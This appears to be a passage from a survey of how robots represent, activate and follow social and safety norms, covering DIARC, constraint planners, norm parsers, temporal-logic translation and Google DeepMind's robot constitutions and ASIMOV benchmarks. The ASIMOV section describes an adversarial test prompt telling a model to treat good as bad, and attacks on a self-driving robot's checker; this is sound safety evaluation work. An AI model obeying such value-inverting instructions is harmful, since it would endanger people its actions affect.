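The refusals in the 2015 and 2022 papers all come from demonstrations by the people who built the system. The demonstrations used real robots, and Scheutz and colleagues describe theirs as fully autonomous, so they show that DIARC can refuse a spoken command and explain why. But the builders chose the commands and wrote the rules that apply to them. Neither paper reports how often the robot refuses a command it should accept or accepts one it should refuse. Briggs and Scheutz called their videos a proof of concept. They planned to run the software on many combinations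 of commands and situations and have people rate the answers, but the evidence in the 2022 paper is again a handful of dialogues.

In experiments with more people, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured cans, including a red one that it had just finished building. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, and complied only after repeated requests. Briggs and colleagues conclude from such studies that a robot's objections can dissuade people. However, a hidden person controlled the robot in these "Wizard of Oz" studies, so they are not evidence that DIARC would object at the right moment.

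DIARC's developers acknowledge the limits of hand-written rules. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (2016), Scheutz describes a child who pretends to play catch with a robot and then ducks, so that the ball flies out of an open window. He admits that his programs are a long way from handling such cases. In 2022, he and his colleagues still called the general problem "AI-hard", because a robot would have to foresee long-term effects and risks to uninvolved people, and do so quickly, since people do not like to wait. They suggest that a robot without enough time should refuse or say that it has not checked everything.

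In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) propose comparing each planned action with remembered situations, so that designers need not write a rule for every case. In their example, a kitchen robot is about to approach a person from behind with a knife. The most similar situation in its memory is an attack with a baseball bat, so it changes its plan to give a warning first. The new plan is most similar to a situation in which someone carrying a hot saucepan warns others, which is acceptable.

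The example also shows that the method could be fragile. The bat scored 0.4465 for similarity, and a pleasant surprise with a bouquet of flowers scored 0.4285. The algorithm checks only whether the most similar situation is acceptable. If the flowers had scored 0.02 more, the robot would have carried the knife up behind the person without warning.

### Criticism from a rival, and a link to learned control

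In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) object that DIARC lacks explicit metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge and reasoning. They add that it has no formal ontology to support systematic diagnosis. An ontology is a structured model of the kinds of things in the world and how they are related. They are developing a competing architecture, HARMONIC.

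Scheutz and colleagues claimed in 2022 that DIARC is capable of "deep architectural introspection", which it uses to find the causes of its own faults. The squat dialogue partly supports this claim, since the robot checks its own script for steps it cannot perform. HARMONIC's robot does more in a similar situation. When it lacks details about a thermostat it has to fetch, it follows a stored plan and asks a teammate for them, whereas DIARC's robot states what it doesn't know and leaves the next step to the person. But Oruganti and colleagues compared their reasoning system with six language models, not with DIARC, so their results do not show which architecture monitors itself better.

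The complaint about ontology matters more for norms. The published harm rule mentions only knives, so a robot told to let go of scissors would obey unless someone had written another rule. One rule would be enough if an ontology classified both as sharp objects. The 2016 proposal moved in this direction with a rule that applies to anything with a sharp edge.

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes a system that connects DIARC to OpenVLA, a neural network that converts camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. Such a network has no list of conditions to which a designer could add a norm. The system sends the user's command from DIARC to OpenVLA, which acts in a simulated environment. While OpenVLA acts, the system translates the network's internal activity, which consists of 33 layers of 4,096 numbers each, into statements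 for DIARC's belief store.

If the translation is accurate, DIARC could apply its rules to movements that nobody programmed. The knife rule, for instance, depends on the belief that the robot is holding a knife, whichever program made it pick the knife up. If the translation left out the knife, the rule would not apply and nothing would make DIARC refuse the order to let go.

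## Activating the right norms: a robot that will not photograph a washroom

DIARC's original list of forbidden actions applied everywhere, so it could not allow photographs in a corridor but forbid them in a washroom. In 2021, Jackson and colleagues added two programs to the architecture to fix this. One recognises where the robot is, and the other is a planner that rejects any plan that would break a norm there.

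### From a laser scan to a constraint

The robot carries a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The place recogniser divides the cloud into small boxes and learns which boxes best distinguish one place from another. It then outputs a label such as "corridor". Unlike a camera, the scanner works in poor light. A few people standing nearby are also less likely to block its whole view than a camera's.

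The goal manager turns the label into a statement, in(corridor), and sends it to the planner with every request for a plan. It also sends the goal and the robot's available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. These descriptions use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems.

Jackson and colleagues write a norm as a context C, an arrow and one of the three deontic operators applied to x, which stands for actions or states. The planner translates norms into constraints on every step k of the plan:

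| Norm | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C ⇒ forbidden(x) | ∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩) | C and x are never true at the same step |
| C ⇒ obligated(x) | ∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ ¬x⟨k⟩) | x is true at every step at which C is true |

The planner combines these constraints with those for the goal and the actions into one Boolean formula. A solver then looks for a way to make the whole formula true. Any solution is a plan that reaches the goal and breaks no norm, so every norm is a hard constraint.

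The norms add little to the formula. Twenty norms and a 50-step plan produce about 1,000 constraints, a modest number for a modern solver. Finding the plan is harder, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how long their planner took.

### "Report occupants" in four rooms

In the test, a person tells the robot to "report occupants" in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. The robot can report the occupants only after taking a picture, and it can take a picture only after making a noise to get people's attention. The only norm forbids taking pictures in the washroom. DIARC records every action the robot performs, so the constraint is that did-take-picture and in(washroom) must never both be true.

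In the corridor, lab and study room, the planner returns all three actions in order. In the washroom, the same plan would fail at the second action:

| Point in the plan | Records so far | Washroom norm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Kept |
| After the noise | did-attention-noise | Kept |
| After the picture | did-attention-noise, did-take-picture | Broken |

The robot has no other way to report the occupants, so the solver finds no plan. The planner instead returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of constraints that cannot all be true. In this case, the core shows that taking a picture is incompatible with being in the washroom.

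We can reconstruct the conflict from four statements: the robot is in the washroom, its goal is to report the occupants, reporting requires a picture, and pictures are forbidden in the washroom. If any one of these were false, there would be no conflict. The noise is not part of the conflict, so a good explanation to the person would omit it. The planner also detects the conflict before the robot does anything, whereas the old step-by-step check would have let the robot make the noise first.

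This was a small demonstration. To avoid gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers played back laser scans recorded earlier, and the robot did not carry out any of the plans. Jackson and colleagues left turning the core into a spoken refusal for future work. Nobody outside the team took part, and the paper does not report how often the recogniser labelled a place correctly. The test shows that the programs can exchange the right information, but not how reliably a robot would respect privacy in a real building.

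### What the formulas cannot express

The planner has no formula for permission. It doesn't need one to allow an action, since the robot may do anything the constraints don't rule out. But without one, a permission can't override a prohibition. If a plumber wants the robot to photograph a leak in the washroom, someone has to rewrite the prohibition to include an exception.

Obligations cause a more serious problem, because x must be true at every step. Suppose the robot ought to greet people in the corridor, and the designer writes this as in(corridor) ⇒ obligated(did-greet). The robot starts the plan in the corridor and has not greeted anyone, so it has already broken the norm. The solver then finds no plan for any goal, including greeting someone. The formula works for conditions the robot has to maintain, such as a low volume, but cannot express "greet them at some point".

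PDDL itself could express this, because its third version, which Jackson and colleagues use, has operators such as "sometime" and "sometime-after". These operators would also suit norms that depend on events. For example, Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that adds an apology to its plan after bumping into someone at a post office, though they report no test results.

Conflicting norms also leave the planner without a plan. If one norm requires the lights in a room to be on and another requires them to be off, the robot can't even plan to leave. Given the same conflict, a classical theorem prover can permit everything. Refusing everything is usually safer, and an engineer could at least use the core to find the two norms and fix them.

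### A photograph taken in the corridor

The washroom constraint refers to the record did-take-picture, which none of the three actions removes. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss the consequences, so what follows is our inference.

Suppose the robot could also move between rooms, and someone asked it to photograph the corridor and then check the washroom for leaks. After the photograph, did-take-picture would remain true, so entering the washroom would violate the constraint. The planner would reject this plan even though the robot would take no pictures in the washroom. If the order didn't matter, the planner could send the robot to the washroom first.

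The record probably does not last from one command to the next. If it did, the robot would have treated "report occupants" as already achieved in the second room, but it planned all three actions in every room where pictures were allowed. The problem would therefore arise within a single plan, and the test could not reveal it because none of the three actions moves the robot.

A designer could avoid it by making "not in the washroom" a precondition of taking a picture. The planner would then check the robot's location only when it was about to use the camera.

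### A one in ten chance of a washroom

The place recogniser gives the goal manager a single label with no measure of confidence. Suppose a scan suggests a 90% chance that the robot is in a corridor and a 10% chance that it is in a washroom. If the recogniser outputs the most likely label, the planner receives in(corridor), the norm stays inactive and the robot takes the picture. In one out of ten such cases, it photographs people in a washroom.

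The robot could weigh the possible harm instead. Suppose a useful report is worth 1, a photograph in a washroom is worth −50, and refusal is worth 0.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the picture | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Ask someone first, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

Asking is the best choice here, provided the answer is correct. If the robot can't ask, it should refuse whenever the harm is more than nine times the benefit. The designer could keep the Boolean planner and give each norm its own threshold. With these values, the ban on pictures should apply whenever the chance of being in a washroom exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

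The value of 50 is invented, but people seem to care about such errors. In a survey reported in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), 66% of participants would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces. Colour images worried them most, and 77% thought these could violate privacy. Depth images seemed less intrusive. This is a reason to recognise washrooms by laser, since a robot that needs a camera image to identify a room has to take a picture before it knows whether pictures are allowed.

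### Norms that belong to roles

A place label does not show whether a person is a cleaner or a visitor. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) instead groups norms into institutions, such as a shop or a football match. An institution consists of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. For example, the norm "the buyer must pay" does not specify a particular person or kind of money.

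A "grounding" connects the institution to a particular place. It specifies, for example, that a robot called Nao is the buyer, that handing something over counts as paying, and that cash is the form of payment. These links work like constitutive norms. The software checks whether each participant can do what its role requires and whether each role has an allowed number of participants. The same institution can then apply to people, robots or both.

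Tomic and colleagues define a norm's meaning as the set of event sequences that comply with it, so norms can specify order, as in "pay before receiving the goods". Their "must" means that the agent performs the action at least once, so it would cover the greeting that the washroom planner could not handle.

The researchers tested the system with a children's game. A runner has to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each, while a catcher follows. Two robots played first, one in each role. A child then replaced the robot runner, and the researchers had to change only the grounding. They report no measurements of how well either game went, so the test mainly shows that the same norms can be reused.

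The formula for "must" is weaker than the rules of the game because it leaves out the object of the action. A runner who says one word at one letter has met the obligation to say words, although the text of the paper requires a word for every letter.

A designer could use roles to forbid visitors to take photographs in a washroom while allowing a maintenance robot to photograph the pipes. But the robot would still have to find out which institution applies and who has which role. In the test, the researchers supplied both. The system also gives each agent only one role, and Tomic and colleagues leave open how to combine institutions, such as a game and the school where children play it.

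### Contexts learned from a survey

*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) describes a program that learns which features of a situation matter. It was trained on a survey in which people rated the priority of norms in household situations described by 11 features. From these ratings, the program builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next.

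The learned tree first checks for danger. If there is little or none, it next checks the robot's task. If there is danger, it checks the robot's location, and in private rooms such as bathrooms it then checks for an emergency. The emergency check could help where the washroom norm is too rigid, for instance if someone has collapsed and a picture would help a doctor.

Each path through the tree ends with a predicted priority for every norm, and norms with a priority above a threshold become active. The tree also stores predictions at intermediate points, so a robot that can't tell whether there is an emergency can use the prediction based on what it has established so far.

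The robot then selects a policy that it computed in advance for that combination of active norms. Each policy comes from a small Markov decision process, which avoids the need for a single model containing every norm. Switching between policies can trap the robot in a loop, because one may send it into a room and the next may send it back out. The robot checks for such loops and, if it finds one, uses a policy that accounts for both sets of norms. In the worst case, where all the norms interact, the combined model is as large as the one the method was meant to avoid.

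On randomly generated problems, the small models took far less time to compute than the full one and earned only slightly less reward. In a driving simulation, the agent obeyed speed limits and a stop sign but ignored them in a hospital emergency. Krishnamoorthy also built four household scenes in the video game Minecraft. In one, a robot sees a fire on a stove just as a child enters the kitchen. It puts out the fire first if the child is far away, but moves the child first if the child is approaching the fire.

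The game supplied the identity and position of every object, so these scenes did not test perception. Krishnamoorthy also specified in advance that task and location were the two most informative features. More importantly, the thesis does not report how accurately the tree predicts people's ratings for situations it was not trained on. The tests show that the method can be fast, but give little evidence that it activates the right norms.

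In an unfamiliar situation, the program substitutes the most similar feature it has data on. If it has data on the owner cooking but not on a guest cooking, it applies the owner's norms to the guest. That may be fine in the kitchen, but it would be wrong in the bedroom, where only the owner is allowed to open every drawer.

### Can vision-language models recognise the relevant norms?

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could remove the need for a fixed list of places or features, but recent tests suggest that they often miss the norms that apply in a scene.

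*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos, many of them involving conflicting norms. A model had to choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. The best model got both right for 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the error analysis is still useful. Over 70% of errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, such as giving the wrong norm priority, and less than 25% came from misperceiving the scene.

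*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one culturally important detail. For example, giving someone a plate with four fish on it is offensive in Japan, where the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but a plate with three fish is acceptable. The models had to classify the behaviour in each image as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified both images correctly in only 25.3% of pairs, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

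When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, the highest score rose to 45.3%, achieved by GPT-5.2. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is a greater obstacle than perception, since even this score is below half, but the descriptions doubled GPT-5.2's score from 22.7%. The descriptions may also have drawn attention to the detail that mattered, which a robot would have to pick out for itself. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) likewise found that five models reasoned about norms better from written stories than from images. Only 7.2% of the NormViz pairs used real photographs, so NormViz scores may not carry over directly to images from a robot's camera.

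One of Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks is close to the washroom case. A friend asks the robot to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom. When norms were not mentioned, the planners respected the room's privacy in 0.7% of trials. A general reminder about norms raised this to 16.7%, and an explicit rule against entering someone's bedroom without permission raised it to 71.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to look at a scene and suggest the relevant norm to the planner. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of all scenes, and its suggestions raised Gemini 3 Pro's overall compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. But in the private-room task, Gemini both achieved the goal and respected the norm in only 16% of trials.

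An explicit constraint could help in trials where the planner is given the rule but breaks it. A vision-language model would classify the ball's location as someone's bedroom, and a planner like that of Jackson and colleagues would then reject every plan that involved entering without permission. The robot would still enter if the model misclassified the bedroom as a living room.

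## From spoken or written instructions to stored norms

A planner can reject every plan to enter a bedroom without permission only if it has that norm in its own notation. In most of the systems so far, an engineer wrote the norms. But the people who know a building's norms are its librarians, nurses and residents, and they state them in English. A robot can learn from them directly only if a program translates what they say or the robot can use the English sentence without translation.

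### Four sentences with more than one meaning

| Sentence | What is ambiguous | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may not eat here" | Scope of "not" | ¬P(eat): eating is forbidden | P(¬eat): you are free not to eat |
| "You should knock first" | Operator | Knocking is obligatory | Knocking is advisable |
| "Don't talk unless asked" | Context | Each question permits one answer | The first question lifts the ban for good |
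| "Never leave the door open for long" | Time | 30 seconds, for a cold store | An hour, for an office |

Listeners usually settle these questions without noticing them. For example, they take "may not" as a ban, although it can also express a guess, as in "you may not eat here, because the kitchen closes at nine".

Each sentence has other gaps. "Here" could mean the table, the room or the whole building. "First" means before entering, but nobody has mentioned entering. A robot asked a question may be either allowed or obliged to answer. "Leave open" covers a door the robot opened, but perhaps not one it found open.

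### How Olson's parser handles "You should not eat in the library"

Olson built a parser that turns such sentences into entries with three slots, for the operator, the behaviour and the context. Olson calls an entry a norm frame, but it holds a single norm, unlike the norm frames of Sarathy and colleagues, so "norm record" is a clearer name. The parser belongs to Companion, the architecture behind SocialBot, and handles the library sentence in these steps:

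1. **Parsing.** The language component looks up each word and builds a logical description of an eating event, with "you" as the eater and the library as the place. The description is nested: a "not" contains an "ought to do", which contains the eating.
2. **Choosing between meanings.** The knowledge base has two concepts for "eat", HavingAMeal and EatingEvent. Olson gave the first a score of 20 and the second a score of 1. The program repeatedly picks the highest-scoring meaning that is consistent with its earlier choices, so it picks HavingAMeal. It leaves meanings without a score to the later rules.
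3. **Operator.** A rule looks for an "ought to do" inside a "not" and returns "impermissible".
4. **Behaviour.** Another rule finds the action and the person doing it. It replaces this particular meal and this particular "you" with variables, so the norm covers any meal by anyone.
5. **Context.** A third rule finds the location. It rewrites "the eating happens in a library" as "the eater is in a library", because the context has to be something that can be true before the behaviour starts.
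6. **Storage.** The program creates the record and links it to the sentence it came from.

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Operator | Impermissible |
| Behaviour | ?act is a case of having a meal, and ?agent does it |
| Context | ?agent is in a library |

The third step corrects the scope of "not". In deontic logic, placing "not" outside "ought" would give ¬O(eat), which only means that nobody has to eat in the library. English speakers who say "should not" mean O(¬eat), that people are obliged not to eat there, and Olson's rule produces that reading.

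The second step may introduce its own error. If the knowledge base doesn't classify a biscuit as a meal, the stored norm permits eating biscuits near the books.

Olson tested the parser on 105 sentences. Fifty stated norms and came from etiquette books and websites. The other 55, such as "Karli yelled in the library", were similar but stated no norms. The parser recognised 48 of the 50 norms and ignored 53 of the other 55 sentences, so its precision and recall were both 0.96. For example, it missed "You can play songs at concerts" and mistook "Jack was reading on the airplane" for a norm. Olson checked the 48 records by hand and judged them all correct.

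To measure how much the scores for competing meanings contributed, Olson switched them off. Recall rose to 100% because the scores had been ruling out some of the readings the parser needed. But the records became less accurate, though Olson could not determine by how much because the choice between meanings was now partly arbitrary.

These figures show that the parser's rules fit the 105 sentences, but not how well the rules would handle sentences from a librarian. Olson calls the 105 sentences a training set, and the parser has about fifty hand-written rules, roughly one for every norm in the set.

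The four ambiguous sentences would be harder. Olson's list of phrases and operators includes "can not" and "must not" but not "may not". "Should" and "must" both become "obligatory", so the parser stores advice to knock as a duty. The context rules detect only places and times. If they found neither in "Don't talk unless asked", the parser would by default store an unconditional ban on talking.

Olson discusses two of these words in detail. "Must" can express a duty or just a means to an end. For example, a poisoner who "must" use arsenic has no duty to use it. Olson interprets "may" in a statement as "optional", because a speaker who thought the act obligatory would have said so. But someone who asks "May I eat here?" is asking only whether eating is allowed.

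A norm record can also grow over several sentences, which Olson considers one of its main advantages. In Olson's example, Karli says, "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula." Later she adds that she is okay with it if her son is asleep, because he is sensitive to smells. Olson adds the condition that the son is asleep to the context slot and concludes that the robot may cook the peppers while he sleeps. But the operator slot still contains "impermissible". By Olson's definitions, the record therefore forbids the cooking when the son is asleep and no longer forbids it when he is awake, the reverse of what Karli wanted. A syntax checker would not catch the error, because every line of the record is well formed.

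### Building a formula word by word

Dzifcak and colleagues had already connected DIARC to a translator of this general kind in 2009. Their paper, *What to Do and How to Do It*, uses a combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word's entry specifies what the word can combine with. A designer also gives each word or phrase a logical expression. When the parser joins two phrases, it also combines their logical expressions.

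Each instruction gets two translations. One is a goal in a branching temporal logic, which resembles LTL but can also distinguish between possible futures. The other is a script of actions in dynamic logic, a logic of programs and their effects, where "a; b" means "do a, then b".

We can follow "Go to the office and knock" with a small lexicon made up for this purpose, leaving out the operators for different futures:

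| Phrase | Combines with | Goal | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| the office | Nothing | office | office |
| go to | A place on its right | λx. F at(x) | λx. go(x) |
| knock | Nothing | F knocked | knock |
| and | An instruction on each side | λq. λp. p ∧ q | λb. λa. a; b |

The symbol λ marks a blank to fill in, so λx. F at(x) means "give me a place x, and I return the goal of eventually being at x". The parser then proceeds as follows:

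1. "Go to" takes "the office". The goal is F at(office) and the script is go(office).
2. "And" takes "knock". The goal becomes λp. p ∧ F knocked, which still needs whatever comes before "and". The script becomes λa. a; knock.
3. The two parts combine. The goal is F at(office) ∧ F knocked, and the script is go(office); knock.

The two translations are not equivalent. The script puts the knock after the walk, but a robot could also achieve the goal by knocking on something else before going to the office. The designer could require this order with a different entry for "and", which would produce F(at(office) ∧ F knocked), but that entry would be wrong for "be quick and be quiet", where the order doesn't matter.

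An engineer can trace every symbol in the result back to a word, and the same parse always produces the same formula. However, somebody has to write a lexicon entry for every word. A robot whose lexicon lacks "never" cannot translate "never enter the office" at all.

### Formulas from a language model

A language model will produce a formula for almost any sentence. The developer gives it the basic statements that the robot can evaluate, such as "open" and "talk", and a few example translations. The developer can also restrict the model's output to symbols that the logic's grammar allows at each point. This guarantees that the formula is well-formed, but it may still have the wrong meaning.

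Suppose a model translates "Never leave the door open for long" as G F ¬open. The formula is valid LTL and looks plausible because it forbids leaving the door open forever, but it allows the robot to leave the door open all weekend, as long as the door always closes eventually. If "long" means more than two minutes, a better translation is G(open → F[0,2] ¬open), in metric temporal logic. A person has to supply the number, because the instruction doesn't contain it.

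"Don't talk unless asked" has at least three plausible translations:

- **A:** G(talk → asked). The robot talks only at steps at which someone is asking.
- **B:** (¬talk U asked) ∨ G ¬talk. The robot stays silent until someone asks.
- **C:** G(talk → pending), where "pending" is true from the moment someone asks until the robot has answered.

One way to check a translation is to have a second program turn the formula back into English and show the result to the speaker. This would catch a formula about the wrong door, but it works badly here because "the robot doesn't talk unless asked" is a natural rendering of all three formulas, so the speaker couldn't tell which one the translation had produced.

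Testing the formulas on example runs is more informative:

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot talks before anyone has asked | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Someone asks, and the robot answers one step later | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| The robot answers, then chats for an hour | Broken | Kept | Broken |

The first run is the obvious test, but it doesn't distinguish the formulas. The second shows that A is useless, since the robot would have to answer while the person was still asking. The third separates B from C. Because LTL is decidable, a program can find runs that satisfy one candidate formula and violate another. It can then ask the speaker whether such a run is acceptable, which a librarian can answer without reading any logic.

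The ambiguity also affects how to interpret accuracy figures for such translators. If a test set lists B as the correct answer, a model that returns C counts as wrong, even though most librarians would prefer C.

A correct formula still leaves choices open, because one legal conclusion can be faithfully translated into many different limits on a robot's movement. Waldner and colleagues call this the "ontological isomorphism gap". For the robot arm with the forbidden centre cell, designers had to choose whether the ban covered the cube's midpoint or its whole footprint, and whether to check the cube's position at separate moments or all along its path. A cube that cuts across a corner of the cell between two checks breaks the ban only if the whole path is checked.

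### Leaving the norm in English

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind put rules written in English, called a constitution, at the start of a prompt to a vision-language model. The model also receives an image, a description of the situation and a proposed action, and judges whether the action violates the constitution. The researchers quote a roboticist who said in 2009 that nobody could build Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" They reply that translation is no longer necessary.

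People can write the rules, but a model generated most of those tested. The process starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera. One model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The first model then generates situations and instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

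Another program merges thousands of these rules into a shorter list, skipping any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. In a further step, called auto-amending, a model generates a case in which a rule gives a bad result and rewrites the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing lifesaving surgery, so the amendment lets it minimise harm instead. This resembles the way Townsend and colleagues add "unless" clauses to SLEEC rules, except that here a model produces the objections.

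To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from such images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The score is the share of actions for which the model agrees with human judgements of whether the action is undesirable, based on 1,140 human labels. The team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro under two conditions. In the adversarial condition, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow any constitution strictly.

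| Rules in the prompt | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

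Sermanet and colleagues report the 84.3% as their main result. Most of the improvement over the model without rules comes from the adversarial condition, where a model with no constitution has only its reversed values to follow. Under normal conditions, the gain is only 4.1 percentage points. That comparison is also uneven, because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether the action was undesirable. The winning constitution was the best of 339, so luck may account for part of its lead.

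Longer constitutions did help when the model's own judgement was compromised. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" leaves little room for twisted values, whereas "do what a good person would do" depends entirely on the model's values. But the winning constitution is about as long as a short novel, which makes it slow to process and hard to review. Sermanet and colleagues claim human review as one of the advantages of written rules. Amending a constitution does not always help either. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

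In a live demonstration, the model watched a video call and judged instructions about a knife. It allowed the user to cut a banana but refused when a hand lay on the board, citing its rule against harming living things. In another trial, it refused to cut the banana because it classified the fruit as a fragile item. Applying the rule required the model to interpret "fragile", and it did so badly in this case.

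The team also tested whether a separate checking model could stop attacks on a self-driving robot. The model caught all seven dangerous commands with some constitutions, and also with suitable prompting and no constitution. The test included no safe commands, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

### Newer versions of ASIMOV

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with three parts: 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 generated videos of accidents, and 164 images paired with a written limit on the robot. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They were worse at judging how a proposed action would affect the injury, with a best score of 74%.

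The third part most closely resembles giving a robot a norm in its prompt. For example, a model might be told that it cannot lift anything over 20 kg and then asked to point to the objects it may lift. The models broke the rule, by pointing to at least one forbidden object, in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, but the result shows that a model can contain a great deal of information about danger and still fail to apply a rule in its prompt.

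Jindal and colleagues reduced the violations by training a model on just 200 examples to list every object in the image and mark each one as satisfying or violating the rule before answering. Its violation rate fell below those of all the major models tested, and its reasoning became half as long. The rule was still in English, but the model now applied it object by object, much as a program evaluates a formula that begins "for every object".

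In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that plan a robot's actions and call other programs to carry them out. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help matters for ambiguous norms, since a robot that doesn't know what "for long" means could ask. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims "significant gains" in following safety instructions for the new planning model. Both sources are the developer's own announcements.

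*ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. The distinction is sound, though the paper also promotes its own compliance framework. A hospital could not tell from a high score whether the robot may enter its pharmacy. Google DeepMind does not rely on the model alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes reasoning about safety as one layer above separate systems for functions such as collision avoidance.

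These benchmarks mostly concern injuries and physical limits. Some of the generated constitutions include rules about politeness and privacy, but the scores give little indication of how well a model would follow social norms such as keeping quiet in a library.

### Translated norms or English ones?

English rules cover far more situations than formulas do. "Avoid harming living things" applied to the hand on the chopping board although nobody had written a rule about hands and knives, whereas DIARC's published harm rule covers only knives. A formula needs a sensor or program to evaluate each of its basic statements, so "be considerate to readers" can't be usefully translated into one. However, the English rule covers such cases only as well as the model interprets it, as in the banana example.

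Formulas are much easier to check than norms written in English. The SLEEC tools can search a whole set of rules for conflicts before the robot runs, and a planner with hard constraints never chooses a plan it has identified as forbidden. Sermanet and colleagues leave the detection of conflicts in a finished constitution to future work, and developers can test a model's judgement only on examples. But a solver doesn't check whether a formula matches the sentence it came from, so it would not flag a rule that let the door stay open all weekend. A librarian can at least read a constitution written in English.

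Planners and models differ less in how well they can explain their decisions. A planner can derive its explanation from the constraints that blocked the plan, so the explanation matches the decision, but someone has to turn it into readable English. A model can produce an explanation in ordinary language that cites the rule it applied, gives a reason and suggests a safer action, but its stated reasons don't guarantee the right action. In one of Jindal and colleagues' examples, a robot must not touch anything hot from friction and has to point to the items it may handle. Before the extra training, the model misinterpreted the request as asking for forbidden objects, so it correctly identified a smoking rope as too hot to touch and then pointed to it.

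A robot could keep the speaker's sentence alongside the formula, as Olson's link between record and sentence already allows, and use a model to judge only the norms that nobody can translate into a formula. "Never leave the door open for long" would become a formula once someone chose a number of minutes, while "be considerate to readers" would stay in English.

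## Indirect requests: politeness norms in robot dialogue

Translating instructions into formulas or checking them against a constitution works best when people say what they mean. "Can you bring me a coffee?" is literally a question about the robot's abilities, but the speaker wants coffee.

Speech acts are actions people perform by speaking, such as asking, promising and ordering. Scheutz and colleagues credit the idea to the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. In an indirect request, the speaker makes the request through another speech act, such as asking a question or stating a fact ("I could use a coffee").

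Norms affect indirect requests in two ways. First, they limit what the speaker may properly say. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) point out in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* that "Get me some water" would be rude in a restaurant, even though the waiter is there to take orders. Second, norms determine how the waiter should understand the polite version, "Can you get me some water?" Here they work like constitutive norms, because a question about ability counts as a request in a restaurant. When an engineer is testing a robot's arm, the same question may be about ability.

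### How people talk to robots

Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found that people tend to phrase their instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with established conventions, even though a machine cannot take offence.

Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, studied indirect requests with 49 people and a small wheeled robot that a hidden person controlled. About half the participants ordered three courses in a mock restaurant, and the rest told the robot to knock down three towers of cans. In each setting, the robot either complied with indirect requests or took them literally. When it took them literally, it answered "Could you...?" with "Yes, I am able to do that", responded to "I'll have..." with thanks for "that interesting prediction", and then asked for the order again.

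Of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, 52% were indirect. The typical share varied greatly with the setting and the robot:

| Condition | Typical share of indirect utterances | 
|---|---|
| Restaurant | 75% |
| Towers of cans | 16% |
| Robot that understood indirect requests | 100% |
| Robot that took them literally | 40% |

One participant asked the literal robot for water in about ten indirect ways before trying "My order is water", which worked. The participant then ordered cake and noodles the same way. The median participant needed six utterances to complete the task with the literal robot and four with the other robot. Participants also found the literal robot more annoying and harder to interact with, but still rated it positively.

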